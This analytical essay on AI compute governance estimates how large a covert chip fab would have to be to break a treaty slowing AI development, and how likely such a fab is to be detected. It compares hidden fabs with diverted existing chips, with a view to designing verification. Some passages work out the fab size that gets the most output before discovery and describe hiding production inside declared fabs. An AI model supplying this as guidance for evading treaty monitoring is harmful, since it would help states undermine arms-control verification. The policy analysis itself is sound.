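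How useful that is depends on how much computing power everyone else has. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow AI development and delay superintelligence until 2040, while declared computing power keeps growing. The scenario assumes about 200 million H100-equivalents worldwide at the start of 2029, and in one branch a covert Chinese project has about 500,000. One reader took that branch to mean the covert project would reach superintelligence in about 2044, compared with 2031 in an open race. The group attributes the delay to how little computing power the covert project has.

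A member of the group adds that a covert project with 100,000 GPUs would gain little strategic advantage under Plan A but might gain a lot if the world had shut down AI development and dismantled its chip industry. By 2040, such a project might have improved its algorithms ten- or a hundredfold while everyone else made no progress.

Scher and colleagues argue instead that the risk comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the world total. The two views partly concern different dangers. A state that wants a military or economic lead needs a large stock of chips compared with its rivals. But the number of chips with which a state could lose control of a dangerous system doesn't depend on how many its rivals own, although their AI systems might help contain the damage. An agreement to prevent loss of control therefore has to cover smaller fabs than one meant to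 preserve a balance of power.

### What size of fab that takes

The table shows how many wafers a factory would have to start each month to make each stock in two years of production, counting only flawless H100-sized dies.

| Dies in two years | 0.1 defects per cm² | 0.3 defects per cm² | 0.5 defects per cm² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 15 | 75 | 380 |
| 100,000 | 150 | 750 | 3,800 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,500 | 7,500 | 38,000 |

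The right-hand column overstates how many wafers a competent violator would need. At 0.5 defects per square centimetre, a design with spare cores would cut the 3,800 wafers a month to about 340, and joining four small dies would cut it to about 150, before losses in assembly. But the table also counts every die as equal to an H100, and a die made on a 7 nm-class process would be slower.

By the SMIC-based estimate, which allows for slower chips and packaging losses, making 100,000 H100-equivalents in two years would take about 725 wafers a month. A line with 100 to 150 tools might produce that many. Making a million in the same time would take about 7,250 wafers a month, slightly more than Morgan Stanley's estimate of all the wafers SMIC was making for Huawei's AI chips.

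Memory is a tighter limit on the largest stock. With eight HBM stacks per processor and the same packaging losses, 100,000 H100-equivalents would use about 1.7 million stacks, or 13% of the 13 million that SemiAnalysis says China acquired. A million H100-equivalents would use about 17 million, more than the whole stockpile. A small fab could plausibly supply 100,000 H100-equivalents using hoarded memory, but supplying a million would also require a large secret memory industry, or a design without HBM.

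These requirements would fall over time if algorithms kept improving threefold a year, the rate cited earlier. A violator that needed 100,000 H100-equivalents when production started would need only about 13,000 after just under two years, about as many as a 100-wafer line would have made by then. If algorithms improved only 1.5-fold a year, the line would take three and a half years to meet the requirement. With no improvement, it would take more than 14 years.

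This is the best argument for taking a 100-wafer line seriously, but it depends on who makes the improvements. An agreement that restricted research would slow them, and a covert project might have too few researchers to keep up the old pace alone. Progress can also come in jumps that an average rate hides. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that one invention, the transformer architecture behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress. A similar discovery could make a fab's output useful with little warning.

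### Why staying small helps little

If a fab makes *m* chips a month and has a constant chance *h* of discovery each month, it runs for 1/*h* months on average. Its expected output before discovery is then

*E* = *m* / *h*

Part of the chance of discovery comes with any working line, because even the smallest needs about a hundred tools and 200 people. Another part grows with the number of wafers, through power use, deliveries and the size of the building. For a fab that starts *w* wafers a month, a simple version is

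*h* = *a* + *b* × *w*

where *a* is the fixed part and *b* is the extra chance that each wafer adds.

The numbers in the next table are illustrative. The monthly chance of discovery is 2% for a fab of any size, plus one percentage point for each 1,000 wafers a month. If each of 200 staff had a one-in-1,000 chance of exposing the fab in a year, they would account for 1.7% of the fixed 2%, and suppliers' records could account for the rest. Each wafer yields 5.75 H100-equivalents, as in the SMIC-based estimate. The last two columns add three years of construction and development, during which the fab faces the same chance of discovery but makes nothing useful.

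| Wafers a month | Chance of discovery each month | Average months before discovery | Expected output once running | Chance of surviving the first three years | Expected output from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.01% | 50 | 2,900 | 48% | 1,400 |
| 100 | 2.1% | 48 | 27,000 | 47% | 13,000 |
| 1,000 | 3% | 33 | 190,000 | 33% | 64,000 |
| 10,000 | 12% | 8 | 480,000 | 1% | 4,800 |

A running fab that makes 100 wafers a month stays secret for an average of 15 months longer than one that makes 1,000, but its expected total output is a seventh as large. Going down to 10 wafers a month adds almost no secrecy. Outsiders would nearly always find a large fab during construction.

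Under these assumptions, the best size for the violator is about 1,500 wafers a month, which gives an expected output of about 68,000 H100-equivalents. A verifier who assumed that a rational violator would build the smallest possible line would be looking for too small a fab. The most worrying covert fab is probably several times larger than the technical minimum and several times smaller than a commercial fab.

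A few lucky fabs that run for many years raise the expected output, so the average alone is an incomplete measure. The probability that a fab survives long enough to deliver a particular stock is also useful, and it depends heavily on the fixed part of the risk.

| Fixed chance of discovery each month | 100-wafer line delivers 10,000 | 1,000-wafer line delivers 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 73% | 45% |
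| 2% | 32% | 20% |
| 4% | 11% | 6% |

Outsiders would usually find either fab in time if the fixed part is 2%, but the smaller fab would usually succeed if it is 0.5%. The lower figure is plausible, since a one-in-5,000 annual chance per employee would give about 0.33% from staff. Nobody has measured the rate well enough to choose between these rows.

However, a line can stay hidden and still be too small for its purpose. A 100-wafer line would make only 34,500 H100-equivalents in five years, even if nobody found it.

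The model also suggests that verifiers should focus on raising the fixed part. Doubling it from 2% to 4% would cut the violator's best expected output from about 68,000 to 21,000, even after the violator adjusted the size of the fab. Doubling the part that grows with size would cut it only to 34,000. Tool registers, suppliers' records and protection for whistleblowers raise the fixed part, while satellite searches mostly raise the part that grows with size.

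Real risks would be less regular than this. Discovery might become more likely each year as intelligence agencies collected more clues, or less likely once construction had ended. An agency might find the fab and say nothing, or other states might fail to act. Either way, the violator would keep the chips it had already made unless somebody found those too.

### Several sites

Splitting production among several fabs repeats the fixed part of the risk of discovery at every site. If a line of 1,000 wafers a month were divided into five of 200, total output would stay the same, but the chance that somebody finds at least one site would rise from 3% a month to about 11%. If the first discovery exposed the whole programme, expected output from running fabs would fall from 190,000 to about 52,000.

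If each site were completely isolated from the others, the result would reverse. Losing one would remove only a fifth of the output, and each would be slightly harder to find than the single large fab. The five together would make about 260,000 H100-equivalents on average.

The five sites are unlikely to stay completely isolated from one another, though. Together they would need about 500 tools and 1,000 staff. Because they would run the same process, their engineers would probably come from the same declared fab, and they would compete for the same few scanners and types of photoresist. A verifier who finds one covert fab should therefore search for others through its suppliers and its staff's former colleagues.

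### What the published judgements rest on

Scher and Thiergart think secretly building a chip supply chain looks very difficult, and that international rules combined with whistleblower programmes may be enough to detect an attempt. They point out that fewer than 20 facilities make cutting-edge AI chips. They also think tracking critical equipment such as EUV machines could probably prevent covert production for years.

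The difficulty of building a supply chain matters less to a state that already has one. The 2024 argument about tracking EUV machines has also weakened. A covert fab can do without EUV, and neither China's own immersion scanners nor the Shenzhen prototype came from ASML.

They also warn that highly capable AI might open other ways to make chips. It would probably help most with process engineering, where an isolated team has the fewest people to ask, but it would not supply a scanner or fresh photoresist. If it let the fab employ fewer engineers, fewer people could reveal the secret.

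Scher and Thiergart suggest that verification should aim to make violations far more difficult, for example by making a prohibited training run take more than 100 times as long. A project relying on a 100-wafer line would be slowed that much at first, even if nobody found the line. With the line's first-year output, a training run would take about 145 times as long as it would with a million H100s. With five years' output, it would take about 29 times as long.

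Koopmanschap and Barten go further and call covert fabs for frontier AI chips infeasible today. They cite the complexity and size of such a fab and the small number of companies that control key steps, such as TSMC, which dominates advanced packaging and has no rival at comparable scale or yield. But a covert fab needs neither TSMC's scale nor its yield, so TSMC's dominance is a weaker barrier than it sounds. The shortage of HBM suppliers is a stronger one, at least for a violator without a stockpile.

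They expect covert fabs to become feasible later because the required size and complexity will drop as compute thresholds fall. This is only partly right. Lower thresholds make the output of the smallest working line more valuable, but the line still needs about a hundred types of tool. The required size and complexity would drop only if better algorithms made older chips good enough. By the earlier estimate, a 100-wafer line with few defects could already make about 4,200 H100-equivalents a year on a 12 nm-class process.

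"Infeasible" therefore seems right for a country with no advanced chip industry, but "very difficult" seems closer for one that already makes 7 nm-class chips. That country would still have to transfer a process without anyone noticing which staff had left, obtain a hundred tools and keep 200 people quiet for at least five years.

In a supplement to its scenario, the AI Futures Project estimates that a covert Chinese effort to divert chips, beginning a year before the deal, could obtain 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The median is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before any allowance for later detection. These figures cover existing chips that China holds back, not chips from a hidden fab. A commenter asked how a covert project would replace worn-out GPUs and did not remember the supplement addressing this.

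A news summary, *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), reports that the plan assumes untrackable computing power will not become feasible for ten years. That would be a reasonable guess for a state starting without a chip industry, but on the long side for China. If the violator could copy a working process from a declared fab and nobody found the secret line, a 1,000-wafer line could deliver more than 100,000 H100-equivalents within five years, with three years of preparation and two of production.

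### A new fab or hidden old chips

Koopmanschap and Barten expect hidden data centres to become the main problem before hidden fabs do, and the number of existing chips supports this view. They count 20.2 million frontier AI chips, of which Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could also trace many of the other 4.5 million, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. A 100-wafer line would need about 145 years to make a million H100-equivalents.

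The gap could widen before an agreement begins. The 1.5% of chips that Plan A leaves untracked would amount to 3 million H100-equivalents in 2029. Those would not all belong to one state, but even a tenth of them would be more than a small fab could make in a decade.

Keeping back old chips is also simpler. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) describes smuggling to China as a present problem, but a state may not need to smuggle. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party found that China also buys large volumes of advanced AI chips lawfully. A government could buy chips openly before an agreement and then fail to declare some of them. Baker adds that chips might go missing later, in transit or from a facility that is supposed to destroy them.

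The chips also wouldn't have to sit in one conspicuous building. Scher and Thiergart think a state could probably hide a cluster of 5,000 AI chips if it already had them. They describe a training run on 100,000 H100s spread over 20 such sites, and think a violator would accept a cost penalty of, say, 30%. If they are right, searching for data centres can't make up for a failure to control the supply of chips.

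A fab's main advantage is that it can replace chips as they fail. Good public data on how long AI chips last are scarce. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) cites Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, which was interrupted 419 times in 54 days, or about 0.17 times per chip per year. Most interruptions don't destroy a chip, and some have nothing to do with the chips. But if each one had permanently removed a chip, about 40% of the stock would remain after five years. The commenter on Plan A guessed that most GPUs break after about five years, which is a similar rate of loss.

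Even at that pessimistic rate, a small fab would take a long time to overtake a hidden stock. Suppose one state hides 500,000 H100-equivalents on the day another begins to build a 100-wafer line. If the line takes three years to start production, its surviving chips would match what remained of the hidden stock only after about 15 years. A 1,000-wafer line would catch up in about six. The smaller line could maintain a stock of about 40,000 H100-equivalents indefinitely by replacing chips as fast as they failed.

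Diversion is therefore the greater danger for an agreement that lasts about ten years, as in Plan A. A covert fab would matter more under the draft by Scher and colleagues, who want to be able to halt development for decades. A participant in the AI Futures Project discussion thinks hidden stocks might also shrink because new leaders or staff might reveal them, owners might sell chips to a buy-back programme, and intelligence agencies would have more time to search. By then a fab might be the only way for a violator to keep a useful stock.

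Some participants would respond by dismantling the declared fabs and the machines that supply them. One of them expects rebuilding the industry would then take 10 to 20 years. Dismantling would make a covert fab's output more valuable, since nobody else would be making AI chips. It would also make the fab easier to find, because an order for scanner parts or immersion photoresist would no longer have an innocent explanation. Which effect would be larger depends partly on how many older fabs the agreement allowed to stay open, since some of them use the same supplies.

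If the declared fabs stay open, a violator could also hide production inside one of them. A fab that starts 50,000 wafers a month could match a covert line that starts 100 a month by concealing 0.2% of its output. It would already have the tools, the engineers and a mature process, and there would be no separate building to find. To rule this out, inspectors would have to account for almost every wafer, including those the fab reports as scrap.
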